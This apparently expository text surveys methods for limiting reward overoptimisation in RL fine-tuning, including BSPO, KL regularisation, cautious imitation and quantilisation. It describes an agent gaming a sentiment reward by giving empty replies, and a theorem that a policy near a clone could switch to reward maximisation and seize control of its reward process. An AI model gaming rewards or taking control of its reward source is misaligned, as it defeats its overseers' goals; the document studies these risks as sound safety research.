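Dai and colleagues propose behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which uses the reward model's training data to determine which tokens to rule out. Their reward model has a second output that clones the responses in those data. When this output classifies a token written by the policy as unsupported, training assigns the lowest possible value to what follows, while supported tokens keep their normal values.

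In tests that started from Alpaca-7B, the true reward rose throughout BSPO training with reward models of three sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including those that combined several reward models. The KL penalty failed at smaller distances from the starting policy than BSPO reached safely. Dai and colleagues conclude that limiting distance from the starting policy excludes some responses that the reward model can score reliably and allows others that it can't. But BSPO can't correct a reward model that is wrong about responses like those in its training data. These tests also used a gold model instead of people.

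### Close to the clone but far from the person

χPO and PRC both measure departures from the clone, but a developer usually trusts the demonstrator, and the clone is only an estimate of what the demonstrator does. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference can undermine the KL penalty. Their first proof needs only two outcomes.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the clone and the new policy each take it 1% of the time. The KL from the new policy to the clone is zero. The KL from the person to the clone, which cloning is meant to minimise, is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. But the KL from the new policy to the person is infinite, however small the probability of the harmful action, because the policy sometimes does something the person never does.

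Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable rule the demonstrator might be following. Before seeing any data, it gives each rule a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the rule's program in bits, so simpler rules get more weight. It then updates these weights using Bayes' theorem.

For any rule that fits the demonstrations, another rule might be to do the same until a certain event happens, then maximise reward. If the event has never happened, both rules predict the past data equally well, however much of it there is. The second rule needs only a somewhat longer program, which must recognise the event, specify the reward and search for a good plan. If this takes 100 extra bits, the second rule keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first rule's weight.

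A policy that follows the second rule after the event can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while its total KL to the imitator is at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats. This limit holds no matter how long the policy continues or how different it becomes from the demonstrator. For comparison, DPO moved the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 45 nats from its clone, measured over a single summary.

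More demonstrations hardly help, because they rule out a switch only at events that have already happened, and there is always a simplest event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this simplest event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A safe KL budget could therefore grow only extremely slowly with the data.

The theorem shows that a policy of this kind exists close to the clone, but not that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if earning nearly the maximum reward is itself harmful. Cohen and colleagues worry about the case where an agent can secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that supplies it.

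### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, played the student and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. The reward was the positivity of each student reply, scored by a small sentiment classifier. A fixed KL penalty was difficult to tune, so they built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

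The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then often gave empty replies too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the KL budget, but continuing it added very little KL divergence, because a language model assigns high probability to continuing a pattern. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the 256-token conversation.

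If a behaviour takes 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference, the reference shows it in roughly one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing to a student even that often. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

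In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour that the reference policy hadn't ruled out, and the agent exploited it. But another part of the theory is that high-reward policies are simple because they maximise reward, and silence would be simple whether or not it maximised reward. The results also exclude one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

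### Are real clones this open-minded?

An actual clone is a single network, whereas the ideal imitator averages over every possible program. But the clone shares the ideal imitator's objective of predicting the demonstrator well, and Mixtral clearly allowed silence. This makes the argument plausible for language models, but nobody knows how many bits a switch to reward maximisation would take in a real network.

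Neural robot clones can fail in the opposite way. They can be overconfident far from the data, so staying close to them leaves the policy too little room to change.

Posterior behavioural cloning is closer to the ideal imitator. In the cup example, it lets a later policy adopt the unseen handle grip without moving far from the clone, which is what the developer wants if that grip works better. But if the demonstrator avoided the handle because it breaks, and the reward doesn't reflect this, staying close to the wider clone does little to prevent the mistake.

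### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed earlier. It keeps a set of the most credible theories of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, with two theories of the shop's staff:

| Answer | Theory A | Theory B | Cautious imitator |
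|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vague | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| False promise | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If either theory is correct, the imitator never gives an answer more probability than the staff would. Any policy's KL to the imitator is then at least as large as its KL to the staff, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the staff would never make the false promise, a policy with finite KL to the imitator can't make it either.

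This works only if the set contains the true theory. A developer can make that as likely as they wish by keeping more theories, but this leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests become rarer with time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. However, that sum would still be finite if the probability fell as 1/t^0.4, in which case there would be about 400 requests in the first 10,000 steps and the requests would never stop entirely.

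The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator or knows a good way to approximate it. An obvious substitute is to train several clones and take the lowest probability any of them assigns, but they might all share a blind spot. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Limiting how much likelier anything becomes

Quantilisation, which Taylor studied in 2016, is easier to put into practice. It ranks the clone's possible responses by the learned reward and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to each response's probability under the clone. If q is 1%, no response is more than 100 times as likely as under the clone, so a harm that the clone causes once in a million responses happens at most once in 10,000, however wrong the reward is.

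Cohen and colleagues describe quantilisation as closely related to KL regularisation, but quantilisation limits rare responses much more tightly. At q = 1%, the KL to the clone is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A different policy with no more KL than this could give 10% of its probability to a response that the clone gives with probability 10⁻²⁰. Quantilisation could raise that response's probability to at most 10⁻¹⁸. It would also make the switch to reward maximisation in Cohen and colleagues' theorem at most 100 times as likely as it is under the imitator, so still practically impossible.

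Best-of-100 has the same limit, since drawing 100 responses can't make any response more than 100 times as likely. With 60,000 draws, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, the limit is too loose to offer much protection. The limit also has to apply to whole plans. If a robot quantilised each of 100 steps separately at q = 1%, a sequence of actions could become up to 10²⁰⁰ times as likely.

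The same limit applies to good responses. If the clone gives the best answer one time in a million, quantilisation at q = 1% can give it at most one time in 10,000. Unlike the cautious imitator, quantilisation works without help, but it can't rule out a harmful action that the clone sometimes takes and the demonstrator never would.
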